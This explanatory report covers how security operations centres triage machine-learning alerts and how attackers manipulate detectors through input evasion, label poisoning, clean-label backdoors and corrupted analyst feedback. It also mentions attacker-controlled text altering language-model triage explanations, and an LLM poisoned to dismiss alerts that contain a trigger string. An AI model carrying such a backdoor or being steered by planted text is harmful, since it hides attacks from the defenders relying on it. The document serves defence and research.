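# How security analysts decide when machine-learning alerts have been manipulated

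## How an alert reaches a security analyst

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems, examines alerts and responds to attacks. These systems produce far more records than people could read, so the team relies on detectors, which are rules or models that score how likely each event, file or message is to be malicious. Many detectors are now built with machine learning. When a score crosses a threshold or a rule is met, the software raises an alert. An analyst then triages the alert, making a quick first decision to close it or escalate it for deeper investigation.

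Attackers know that detectors determine what analysts look at, so some try to manipulate the detector. An alert is manipulated if an attacker has deliberately changed its score, rank or explanation, or whether it appears at all. This section follows an ordinary alert to show where attackers can make these changes.

SOCs often divide their analysts into tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which tier-1 analysts triage alerts, tier-2 analysts investigate incidents, and tier-3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for threats. The first tier tends to be the most junior, and some organisations outsource it entirely.

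### One login, from log entry to escalation

Suppose somebody signs in to a finance clerk's account at three in the morning with the correct password, on a laptop the clerk has never used and in a country where the clerk has never signed in. The identity system logs the time, account, network address, device and browser, along with an approximate location looked up from the network address. The log entry doesn't record who was at the keyboard or why they signed in.

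A detector then compares the entry with the account's past. Microsoft, whose Entra ID Protection service scores logins to its cloud accounts, documents a check for "unfamiliar sign-in properties" that compares the network address, location, device and browser, among other things. Another check, for "atypical travel", considers how long it would take to travel between two distant login locations. Both checks have gaps. The unfamiliar-properties check stays off for at least five days on a new account while the software learns the user's habits, and an account can return to that learning period after long disuse. The travel check ignores locations that colleagues regularly use.

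The service combines half a dozen properties into a single risk level of low, medium or high, which Microsoft defines as its confidence that an unauthorised party knows the user's credentials. An analyst can open a panel with more detail on why the check fired, but can't see the full calculation. Elastic, a company that sells security-monitoring software, notes in its detection rule *Entra ID High Risk Sign-in* that Microsoft gives no specifics on how it calculates risk. The level can also change later, because some checks take up to 48 hours to appear in the reports. The service automatically dismisses some risks, under the label "AI confirmed sign-in safe", when it finds a false positive or when the user has passed a further identity check or changed the password.

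Elastic's rule then applies a threshold, turning only the high-risk logins into alerts, each with severity "high" and a risk score of 73. If the clerk's login had been rated medium risk, this rule would not have raised an alert, and the login would have stayed in the log. Elastic's own anomaly detectors use a numerical threshold instead. According to Elastic's *Machine learning rules*, anomalies score from 0 to 100, and only those at or above a chosen minimum raise an alert. The risk score used to rank an alert can differ from the anomaly score needed to raise it. An older version of Elastic's *Rare User Logon*, a rule for unusual account names, required an anomaly score of 75 but gave the resulting alert a severity of "low" and a risk score of 21.

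After an anomaly crosses the threshold, other software may merge, promote or drop the alert before an analyst sees it. One Elastic setting combines repeated anomalies for the same user over an hour into a single alert. Microsoft (2026) describes a correlation step that rates a suspicious session token (the digital pass that keeps a user signed in) and a suspicious connected app as medium risk separately but high risk together. SOCs also write exceptions that stop a rule from raising certain alerts. Elastic's *Entra ID Protection* rule recommends considering them for users whose odd logins turn out to be expected behaviour. This prevents repeated false alarms, but it also means no alert if somebody steals that user's password.

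The remaining alerts appear as rows in a queue, usually in a SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers an organisation's logs and alerts in one searchable place. The tier-1 analyst sees something like a rule name, a time, an account, a severity and a score. The login itself may be missing. Elastic notes that its machine-learning alerts contain no fields from the source events, so the analyst has to look them up in the logs.

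Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, watched analysts at a commercial SOC do this work. They distinguish four types of information that an analyst can consult. For the clerk's login these would be something like the following:

- relevance: does this kind of alert matter for this organisation, and is the account one that the SOC protects?
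- additional alerts: did somebody try many passwords on the account an hour earlier, or does the same alert appear every Monday?
- context: what do this account and its usual machine normally do?
- attack evidence: is there any sign that an attack took place and succeeded, such as a new rule that forwards the clerk's mail to an outside address?

The analyst then either dismisses the alert or escalates it to tier 2 with the evidence gathered so far. At the SOC in the study, analysts dismissed false positives, harmless scans, minor policy breaches and failed attacks on internet-facing machines. Tier 2 considers only the alerts that tier 1 escalates, so a wrong dismissal can considerably delay the discovery of an attack.

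Kersten and colleagues observed the unaided work of five analysts, all master's students on internships with about three months' experience. Their alerts came from signatures and hand-written rules rather than learned models. The interns carried out 400 investigations of 200 alerts, including 22 that the researchers had triggered by replaying attacks into the SOC's sensors. They often relied on assumptions about an alert without considering all the relevant evidence. Five interns at one SOC are weak evidence of how common this is. Still, an analyst who works mostly from the rule's name and score has little information that would reveal an error in either.

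SOCs also learn of attacks from sources outside the alert queue. In the latest annual survey of SOC staff by the SANS Institute, a security-training company, 86% of respondents named alerts from endpoint security (software on individual computers) as a trigger for a response, and 78% named automated SIEM alerts. But 77% also named reports from users, and 63% named evidence from proactive hunting (Crowley, 2026, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*). An attack that raises no alert can still be discovered, but later and less reliably.

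### Four outcomes and the base rate

Each event that a detector examines is either malicious or harmless, and the detector either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. In a hypothetical SOC, systems record 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious. The detector catches 90% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
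| **Malicious event** | Hit: 90 | Miss: 10 |
| **Harmless event** | False alarm: about 1,000 | Correct dismissal: about 998,900 |

Five measures follow from the table:

- Base rate = (hits + misses) / all events = 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01%
- Sensitivity = hits / (hits + misses) = 90 / 100 = 90%
- False-positive rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct dismissals) = 0.1%
- Precision = hits / (hits + false alarms) = 90 / 1,090 ≈ 8%
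- False-alarm share = false alarms / (hits + false alarms) = 1 − precision ≈ 92%

So a detector that is right about 999 of every 1,000 harmless events still fills the queue with alerts of which eleven in twelve are false. The reason is the base rate. Writing b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

precision = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

and when b is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless f is tiny too. A perfect sensitivity of 100% would lift precision only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would lift it to 47%.

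The argument comes from *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), which imagines a small installation with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions that touch ten records each. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, about a third of its alarms would be false at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, and about 98% would be false at one in 1,000. (Axelsson calls the false-positive rate the "false alarm rate" and precision the "Bayesian detection rate".) He thought that most operators would have lost faith in a detector by the time half its alarms were false. He based that guess on research on power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. His concern was later named alert fatigue, the decline in attention and care that follows from too many mostly false alerts.

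Real queues can be much worse than the example. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement at one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks, or one in 10,000, compared with one in twelve in the example. The term "false positive rate" can also be misleading. The same survey uses it for the share of harmless *alerts* that an analyst labels malicious, so it measures the analyst's performance rather than how many harmless events the detector flagged.

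In the bottom row of the table, ten of the roughly 998,910 events that raise no alert are malicious, or about one in 100,000. The absence of an alert is therefore excellent evidence that a given event is harmless. This makes it easy for analysts to develop automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, even when other evidence contradicts it.

An analyst's judgment of an alert has the same four possible outcomes. If analysts wrongly close one real alert in ten, the SOC catches 81 of the 100 malicious events, although the detector's sensitivity is still 90%. Analysts may also never reach a decision on some alerts. At five minutes each, 1,090 alerts would take about 91 hours of work a day, or more than eleven full shifts, and a SOC without that many people has to leave some unopened. Ndichu and colleagues count these alerts separately, as the uninvestigated rate.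 An alert's position in the queue can therefore matter nearly as much as whether the detector raised it.

### How far SOCs use machine learning in 2026

Crowley's survey, sponsored by the security vendor Horizon3.ai, drew 444 responses from people who work in security monitoring or operations. Of the respondents, 79% use artificial intelligence or machine learning, but only 36% have made it a defined part of the SOC's workflow. The other 43% use it outside any such workflow. The most common approach, at 38%, is to use a vendor's product without customising it. Another 31% customise existing tools, and 20% build their own. The survey counts detectors and chat assistants together, so it doesn't show how many alert queues depend on a learned model.

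In a second SANS survey, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), 78% of 536 practitioners reported actively using AI in security, up from 50% a year before, though only 27% of the users call their deployment mature. The survey puts anomaly detection, the use closest to the login check above, at 39%. Fourteen companies sponsored it, most of them sellers of security products, and Bromiley works for a security vendor. The only figures that separate kinds of machine learning come from a vendor's own survey on the site of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In that survey, 67% of respondents report supervised learning (models that learn from labelled examples) in their security tools, and 35% report unsupervised learning, which looks for departures from a norm. Vendors have an interest in high numbers, so it seems safest to conclude only that learned detectors are common.

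Bromiley's figures on measurement may matter more for detecting manipulation. Only 37% of respondents track the precision of their AI tools, 25% track sensitivity (also called recall) and 17% track the false-positive rate. Most teams therefore could not fill in the table above for their own SOC, and would have no baseline for noticing that an attacker had changed those values.

### Four ways to change what the analyst receives

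An attacker can prevent an alert from reaching the analyst in three ways. The first is evasion, which means making a malicious event resemble harmless ones closely enough that its score stays below the threshold. In the login example, the attacker would sign in with a location, device and browser that fit the clerk's history. The second is poisoning, which means corrupting the data or labels from which the detector learns. Axelsson warned that an attacker might teach a self-learning detector to treat their intrusions as normal behaviour. The third is to exploit the exceptions and suppression settings applied after the threshold. In each case, an attack that would have raised an alert raises none, and the example queue holds 1,089 alerts instead of 1,090, a difference no analyst could spot by looking.

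An attacker can also manipulate the input to **add false alerts**, using activity meant to cross the detector's threshold. When the purpose is to draw attention away from a real attack, this activity is a feint. The detector still works as designed and its sensitivity doesn't change, but analysts have a longer queue to search. In the example, another 1,000 false alerts a day would cut precision from 8% to about 4%, while the number of real alerts would stay at 90.

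**Changing a score or rank.** An attacker can do this between scoring and the queue, and the effect depends on the SOC's rules. If the clerk's login drops from high to medium risk, a SOC that takes in only high-risk logins won't receive the alert, while one that takes in everything will find it further down the list. An attacker can also interfere with the correlation step, since two medium signals both stay medium if the software fails to connect them. As long as the alert exists, the detector's sensitivity and precision look the same as before, but analysts may open the alert later or not at all.

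An attacker can change an explanation at the last stage, when software attaches a reason or summary to the alert. The software builds that text partly from data the attacker controls, such as file names, messages and what a browser reports about itself. The alert keeps its position and score, but the analyst reads a false account of it. Language-model triage, in which a large language model judges, explains or closes alerts before or alongside a human analyst, gives attackers more opportunity to do this.

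On the screen, manipulation can look exactly like ordinary detector error. A clerk who is travelling sets off the same alert as a thief with the clerk's password, and a thief who lives in the clerk's city may set off no alert, even without tampering with anything. Ordinary error is so common that an analyst who suspected an attacker behind every bad alert would nearly always be wrong. Microsoft acknowledges that its check for anomalous tokens is more likely than normal to produce false positives at low and medium risk. *The State of Detection Engineering 2026* (Williams, 2026) covers a SANS survey of 307 practitioners. Anvilogic (2026), the vendor that took part in the survey, reports from it that 66% of false positives come from vendor-supplied rules.

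The two differ in whether an attacker chooses the errors. The 90% sensitivity in the example is an average over attacks that weren't tailored to the detector. If misses are roughly random, an intruder who produces several malicious events will probably trigger an alert on one of them. But an attacker who has learned how to stay below the threshold can do so every time. The sensitivity for that attacker's events may be close to zero, while the average that the SOC reports, if it reports one, barely changes.

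## Altering inputs so that a detector misses an attack

An intruder can evade a detector by hand, for example by imitating a finance clerk's usual logins. Researchers automate evasion by treating it as an optimisation problem, searching for a change to a program, network connection or email that brings the detector's score below the alert threshold while keeping the attack working.

### Feature space and problem space

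Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give a general statement of the problem. For a detector with a single score, it comes down to this:

find the T that minimises h(φ(T(z))), where T must satisfy Γ

- z is the original malicious object, such as a working piece of malware.
- T is a sequence of changes, and T(z) is the object after the attacker has made them.
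- φ (phi) is the feature mapping, which turns an object into the list of numbers that the model reads. That list is the feature vector.
- h is the detector's score for a feature vector. A higher score means "more likely malicious".
- Γ (gamma) is the set of constraints on T.

The attack succeeds as soon as h drops below the threshold, though a cautious attacker may push it lower to leave a margin.

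Without the constraints Γ, the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could submit an empty file, which would probably score as harmless but would also do no harm. Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints. The attacker must have the means to make the change. The malicious function must survive, which the attacker checks with tests because no general method can prove that two programs behave identically. The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it. It must also withstand routine clean-up, such as the removal of unused code. There may be no solution under these constraints. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that if a detector flags every working variant of a malware sample, no search method can find one that evades it.

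Much research avoids the constraints by working in feature space. Researchers take the feature vector x = φ(z) and look for a perturbation δ that brings the score of x + δ below the threshold. If the model is differentiable, its gradient shows which small changes to x lower the score fastest. A real attacker has to work in problem space, changing the actual program, traffic or message. φ has no inverse, because many programs can produce the same vector and some vectors match no working program.

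Suppose a malware detector treats a call to a certain system function as a sign that a program is harmless. In feature space, adding the call only changes a 0 to a 1, but in a real program the call needs valid parameters and supporting code, which switch on other features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, written η (eta). The detector therefore scores x + δ + η, where x is the program's original features and δ is the change the attacker intended. For software, the attacker usually can't calculate η in advance, and it may raise or lower the score.

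With network traffic, too, editing a recorded value is easier than changing the traffic itself. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, give the example of a detector that uses the length of a connection. Raising that number in a spreadsheet takes a moment, but an attacker has to rewrite the malware so that it pauses. Careless experiments that edit only the recorded values can even produce traffic that can't exist, such as a TCP packet larger than 64 kilobytes. An attacker who alters a phishing email has to keep the link working and the text persuasive.

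Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack requires a set of feature values that the detector misclassifies, but that finding one is not sufficient. The attacker must also produce a working object with those features. A high success rate on feature vectors alone therefore tends to overstate the danger.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with full knowledge has the model's internal parameters and can compute its gradient directly. An attacker with query access can only submit inputs and see the verdicts. They can keep modifying a sample until it passes, or train an imitation of the detector and hope that samples that evade the imitation also evade the original. An attacker with no access to the detector has to guess which features it uses.

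*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker gains from having the parameters of Magika, an open-source Google model that identifies file types. By changing ten bytes, an attacker who had the parameters fooled the model about 90% of the time, while an attacker who had only a separately trained copy succeeded 35% of the time. But the second attacker could approach the first's success rate by training more copies and looking for changes that fooled all of them at once. Keeping a model secret therefore makes attacks harder, but an attacker with similar data and enough computing power can overcome much of that difficulty.

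### Malware detectors

Pierazzi and colleagues tested an attack on DREBIN, an Android malware detector that scores an app on yes-or-no features such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses it contains. Their dataset held about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 10% were malware. The simulated attacker had full knowledge of the detector. Their tool copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones, in places where the code would never run.

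Before the attack, DREBIN detected 5,330 of 5,952 malicious test apps, or 90%. Afterwards it detected none of the modified versions that the tool managed to build. This result doesn't cover all 5,330 apps because some crashed the program-analysis software. Most modifications took less than 100 seconds. The researchers checked that the modified apps started in an emulator and that their basic statistics mostly stayed within the normal range for harmless apps, but they didn't ask analysts to judge the apps.

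*Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a malware detector that looks at which Windows functions each program imports. The study used 3,799 executables, and adding 20 imports cut the share of malware detected from 87.5% to 30%. The method never removes an import, so the malware should keep working. The researchers also tested real files on VirusTotal, which scans a file with dozens of antivirus engines. The number of engines that flagged a file fell by 54.5% on average.

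That average can hide large differences between products. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) tested variants from several malware-modifying tools and found that most of ten leading antivirus products resisted them well, while some other engines on VirusTotal missed many. The overall VirusTotal results from Dautartas and colleagues are therefore weak evidence of how well a particular SOC's antivirus product would perform.

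### Network-intrusion detectors

Apruzzese and colleagues single out a 2019 network-traffic experiment by Aiken and Scott-Hayward as realistic. The attacker knew some of the features the detector used but couldn't see the model or its training data, and got no feedback from the detector. Altering the traffic itself cut detection on IDS2017, a public collection of network traffic, from 99.9% to 70%. The drop was much smaller than in the malware studies, but this attacker knew far less.

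Attackers can evade a detector much more easily when they can see its verdicts. Apruzzese and colleagues also describe an attack on detectors of botnets (networks of hijacked computers), in which a program padded malicious packets with redundant data and learned from the detector's verdicts. It evaded detection in almost 80% of cases, using a few dozen queries per case. They consider this attack less feasible because intruders rarely see a network detector's verdicts.

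### Phishing pages and email attachments

Apruzzese and colleagues recount how researchers attacked the phishing detector built into Google's Chrome browser. Anybody could install Chrome, visit a test page and see whether a warning appeared, as many times as they liked. The researchers used this to work out the type of model, its parameters and its most important features. They then disguised a phishing page so that its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45. This is the result for a single page, so it doesn't show how much the overall detection rate would fall. Apruzzese and colleagues add that the attack would have been harder if the model had run on a remote server.

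Nasr and colleagues tested a mail service with malicious attachments rather than phishing text. Gmail used Magika to send each attachment to a suitable malware scanner, so an attacker who fooled Magika could, for example, get a malicious PDF sent to a scanner for Windows programs. The published model was identical to the one in Gmail, so it was realistic to assume that an attacker had full knowledge of the model. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify the file type in 90% of cases across seven common file types, and the files remained valid.

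The 90% figure is the rate at which Magika misidentified files, not the rate at which malware got through Gmail. The researchers report one demonstration against the whole system. They chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, removed its file extension and altered its bytes, and Gmail delivered it to a second account they controlled. This shows that malware could get through this way, but not how often it would. Google had given permission for the test and has since changed the deployed model.

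### How practical these attacks are

Apruzzese and colleagues judge attacks on network detectors by five things an attacker might control or know: the training data, the features, the model, the detector's feedback, and whether changes apply to real traffic or only to feature vectors. They assume an intruder already controls a machine inside the network, but the model and its training data are normally kept on well-protected machines or with an outside vendor. An intruder who could break into those would have more direct ways to achieve their aims.

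Intruders can't easily tell whether a detector has flagged their traffic, because alerts go to the SOC. They have to infer the verdict from what the defenders do next, which may take days or weeks, and each test sends more suspicious traffic through the network. But some systems block flagged traffic automatically, which reveals the verdict, and a well-funded attacker can buy the same commercial product and experiment on it in private.

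On this account, the most realistic attacker alters real traffic with partial knowledge of the features, no feedback and no access to training data. Research has mostly studied other kinds of attacker. Of the 39 attack scenarios that Apruzzese and colleagues list from papers up to March 2021, 18 assume full knowledge of the model, and only five alter the traffic itself. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that the most practical attacks on network detectors are simple blind changes that need neither gradients nor queries.

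Little evidence comes from real incidents. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Some were demonstrations by academics with no malicious purpose, and others wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wants. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites a joint effort by academics and industry that found no attacker who had computed gradients to craft an attack.

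Malware authors already produce many variants of their files by packing, encrypting and rewriting their code, as Nasr and colleagues note. A successful evasion raises no alert, so it may never enter incident records. The evidence is consistent with easy, improvised evasion being common and mathematically optimised evasion being rare. Optimised evasion could also become easy where the detector is public, as Magika was.

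Practitioners seem to rank the threat low. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security professionals between late 2021 and September 2022. Seven were managers, and only two worked as security analysts. Ten of the 18 named accuracy in normal use as an important factor in choosing a tool, and ten named usability. Only four named robustness to attack, which was also the property they discussed least. Several thought hand-written rules were easier to evade than learned models, because an attacker can work out a rule by sending enough traffic. The researchers chose a varied group and don't claim it represents the profession.

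The interviewees would abandon a tool for too many false positives but were more forgiving of missed attacks. They said that every tool misses some attacks and that another tool may catch them. That is reasonable if the tools fail independently, but the VirusTotal result suggests they don't entirely do so, since the same added imports stopped many engines from raising an alert.

### What evasion does to the queue

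Suppose the attackers facing the example SOC adopt a new evasion method, and the detector's sensitivity falls from 90% to 30%, close to the drop that Dautartas and colleagues measured.

| | Before | During evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious events that raise an alert | 90 | 30 |
| Malicious events missed | 10 | 70 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Alerts in the day's queue | about 1,090 | about 1,030 |
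| Precision | 8% | 3% |

Missed attacks have risen sevenfold, but the queue is only 5.5% shorter. Even if alerts arrived independently at a steady average rate, the daily total would typically vary by about 33 by chance, and weekends and software updates would add to that variation. A drop of 60 alerts on one day would hardly stand out. At five minutes an alert, it would remove five of the 91 hours of review work, and a team that already leaves alerts unopened might not notice.

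Analysts who kept careful records would see the share of alerts that were false alarms rise from 92% to 97%. They would naturally assume the detector had become noisier and tune it to reduce false alarms, rather than look for missed attacks. Checking a few hundred of the events that raised no alert would not reveal the change either, because only about one in 14,000 would be malicious, up from one in 100,000.

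The example also assumes that every attacker uses the new method. If only one intruder used it to hide five of the day's 100 malicious events, the queue would lose four or five alerts and overall sensitivity would fall to about 86%.

### Hardening the detector

Adversarial training adds altered attacks, correctly labelled, to the data from which the detector learns. *REPLICANT* (2026), which concerns malware detectors, describes it as one of the few defences that have consistently shown robustness in experiments. In mathematical terms it is a min-max problem:

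choose θ to minimise Σᵢ max L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), with the maximum taken over δ in Δ(xᵢ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, xᵢ for a training example and yᵢ for its correct label. L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is, and Δ(xᵢ) is the set of changes that the defender expects an attacker to make. The inner step finds the most damaging of those changes, and the outer step adjusts the model to withstand it. This protection covers only the changes in Δ(xᵢ).

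Nasr and colleagues found that training Magika to withstand changes of ten bytes lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training it for 15 bytes lowered accuracy to below 90%. An attacker who changed more bytes than the training had covered still succeeded nearly every time. The researchers judged that, for a service that handles billions of files, this limited protection did not justify the loss of accuracy.

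They chose instead to scramble each file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, using one round of AES, a standard encryption method. An attacker can still train imitations of the model, but these use different keys and so are poor substitutes for the real one. Even an attacker who trained 512 imitations needed to change 50 bytes to reach a 20% success rate. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail. The defence doesn't protect against an attacker who obtains the key, and it can still fail against one who can query the live system many times.

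Other designs are more robust but detect less malware. Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN, spreads its weight over more features so that an attacker has to change more of them. In the test by Pierazzi and colleagues, it caught 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious apps (69%) before any attack, compared with 90% for DREBIN. Every variant that their tool could build then evaded it. A monotonic classifier, in which an added feature cannot lower the score, would stop both malware attacks described above, since they work only by adding features. But Pierazzi and colleagues cite a trial on Windows malware in which this design reduced detection by 13% on average and produced many false positives.

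Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani report in *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* that adversarial training made tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many decision trees, easier to evade. They instead used formal verification, which proves a property for every input in a region rather than testing samples. Here, the property is that the verdict on an event x stays correct for x + δ, for every change δ within a set limit.

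A verifier normally stops once it finds that the property fails. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani altered theirs to continue and record all the regions around known examples where a permitted change flips the verdict. Their prototype, Iceman, labels a new event as a probable evasion attempt if it lies very close to one of these regions. Analysts receive one of four labels and a recommended action, instead of just "attack" or "harmless". In four case studies, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani report detection performance of at least 98%, with or without an attack, and speeds 5 to 115 times those of the best existing method. As with adversarial training, the defender has to guess in advance how much an attacker can change an input.

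Even 98% could be far too low for a SOC, because so few of the events it monitors are attacks. If such a check mislabelled 2% of the harmless events in the example, it would add about 20,000 alerts a day to recover at most 70 missed attacks. The professionals Mink and colleagues interviewed would probably switch it off.

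## Corrupting training data and analyst feedback

Poisoning changes what a detector learns, while evasion leaves the detector unchanged and requires the attacker to disguise every attack. In a SOC, some training labels come from analysts, so an attacker may be able to poison a detector without altering its training files, by triggering alerts that analysts will dismiss.

### How corrupted examples move the boundary

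Without the adversarial step described above, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the total loss over all labelled examples, Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ). If an attacker flips some labels or adds examples, training still works as designed, but it finds the θ that best fits the corrupted data.

Suppose a detector's training data contain 100 logins from a new country on a new device, like the one on the finance clerk's account, and 80 are labelled "malicious". The detector uses that share as its score, so these logins score 0.8, and it raises an alert at 0.5 or above. If an attacker flips 20 of the malicious labels, the score drops to 0.6 and the analyst still gets every alert. After 31 flips, the score is 0.49 and no such login raises an alert. Real models also generalise between similar examples, so the flipped labels would lower the scores of similar kinds of login too.

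An attacker doesn't always need access to the labels. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes an early attack on a spam filter that kept learning from new mail and automatically labelled anything from a blacklisted address as spam. The attackers sent ordinary-looking emails from a blacklisted address, so the filter learned to associate ordinary words with spam.

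### General degradation and backdoors

Some poisoning makes a detector worse overall. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) measured this on a small experimental classifier of network traffic, with 1,134 attack labels in its training pool. Flipping 5% or 10% of those labels had no measurable effect, and the classifier still caught every attack in the test set. When 15% of the labels (170) were flipped, it missed 38.7% of the attacks. The sudden change resembles the login example, where nothing happens until the score crosses the threshold. But the classifier's accuracy varied a lot between training runs even without poisoning, so the 15% figure is unlikely to apply to other detectors.

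The damage from flipped labels also depends on how the detector is trained. *BRFID* (2026) tested federated learning, in which several participants train their own copies of a detector and a central server averages them. When one of three participants flipped 60% of its labels, the accuracy of its own copy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, but the accuracy of the averaged detector stayed stable. Flipped labels can do more damage in a detector that keeps learning. Such detectors often store old examples and replay them during training so as not to forget them. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a flipped label among the stored examples does further damage at every update.

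A backdoor is a narrower form of corruption in which the detector behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. The simplest way to build one is to put the trigger into malicious training examples and flip their labels to "harmless". An attacker who can't change labels can instead put the trigger into harmless files and get those into the training data, which is called a clean-label attack. The labels are correct, but the detector learns to treat the trigger as a sign that a file is harmless, and the attacker later adds it to malware.

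*RAMP* (2026) describes clean-label attacks as stealthier but much harder to carry out. Much of the research is about choosing the trigger. According to *RAMP*, Severi and colleagues used Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a model's output, to find features that would work well as triggers in a malware classifier. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) adds that the values chosen for those features can strongly affect both the attack's success and the defender's chance of finding the poisoned files. A backdoor can also be placed in the triage step. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes a language model deliberately biased to dismiss alerts containing a certain string.

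Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether someone has attacked one narrow class of inputs. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) gives an example from outside security, a classifier that recognises vehicles by sound. Flipping 48 training labels, or 0.5% of the total, made it mistake trucks for cars 95.7% of the time, yet its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so misclassifying every truck could lower overall accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points. The attack used no trigger, so it is only indirect evidence about backdoors.

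Overall accuracy can fall far less in a SOC. In the example from the first section, where 0.01% of events are malicious, a detector that missed every attack would see its accuracy fall from 99.90% to 99.89%. The 0.5% figure also understates the attack. If 3% of the examples were trucks, the 48 flips changed about one in six truck labels, close to the 15% of attack labels that damaged the network classifier. A SOC may have only 30 confirmed examples of some kind of attack, so five wrong labels would be the same share.

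### When a dismissal becomes a lesson

Analysts label an alert each time they close or escalate it, and some triage software learns from these labels. *REFINE* (2026), a triage system for company SOCs, is one example. It attributes disagreements between analysts to different priorities and risk tolerance rather than error, and it assumes that nobody has manipulated the labels. Software that treats analysts' decisions as correct by definition can't distinguish a consistent mistake from a policy.

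Such a mistake can hide later attacks. A hypothetical triage system estimates how often each kind of alert matters by dividing the number that analysts escalated by the number they reviewed. It automatically closes alerts of any kind whose estimate falls below 5%. For one kind of unusual login, analysts have reviewed 40 alerts and escalated four. An intruder with stolen passwords then sets off ten such alerts a week, and the analysts dismiss them all because they mistake the intruder for travelling staff.

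| End of week | Reviewed | Escalated | Estimate | Following week's alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 4 | 10.0% | Shown |
| 1 | 50 | 4 | 8.0% | Shown |
| 2 | 60 | 4 | 6.7% | Shown |
| 3 | 70 | 4 | 5.7% | Shown |
| 4 | 80 | 4 | 5.0% | Shown |
| 5 | 90 | 4 | 4.4% | Closed automatically |

If the analysts had recognised the attack, the estimate after five weeks would be 60%. Instead, from week 6 they see no more alerts of this kind, from this intruder or anyone else who signs in the same way. A single correct escalation would raise the estimate to 5.5% and bring the alerts back, but the analysts have none left to escalate. If the system also counts its own closures as dismissals, the estimate would fall to 2.1% after ten more weeks at the same rate, and it would then take six escalations to bring the alerts back.

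An attacker could exploit the feedback loop even if analysts labeled every alert correctly, as in a clean-label attack. The attacker would first produce harmless logins similar to those planned for the intrusion, and analysts would rightly dismiss the alerts. Once those dismissals had stopped the alerts, the attacker would begin the real intrusion.

### DeepCASE

DeepCASE (Van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022), a research system for reducing analysts' workload, applies each judgement much more widely. It is designed to judge a security event by its context, meaning up to ten earlier events on the same device within the past day. A neural network learns to predict the event from this context and gives each earlier event a weight, called attention, that reflects how much it contributed to the prediction. The weights add up to 1.

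DeepCASE then adds up the attention weights for each type of event and groups sequences with similar totals. It treats two sequences as neighbours if the absolute differences between their totals add up to at most 0.1, which allows about 5% of the attention to shift from one type of event to another. A group needs at least five sequences. DeepCASE passes anything it can't group, or can't predict with enough confidence, to an analyst.

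The analyst examines a sample from each group, typically ten sequences. If the analyst gives them all the same verdict, DeepCASE applies it to the whole group and stores it. When a later sequence matches a group that the analyst judged harmless, DeepCASE discards it without showing it to anybody.

Van Ede and colleagues tested DeepCASE on 10.5 million events from 20 organisations over five months, using existing labels to simulate analysts' judgements. The first month produced 1,642 groups with an average of 1,146 sequences each, and the largest had nearly 584,000. Over the remaining months, DeepCASE classified 86.72% of sequences automatically and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. But the confirmed attacks in the data were those that security staff had already identified, so the result can't account for attacks they had missed. It also doesn't show what would happen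 if an analyst misjudged a group.

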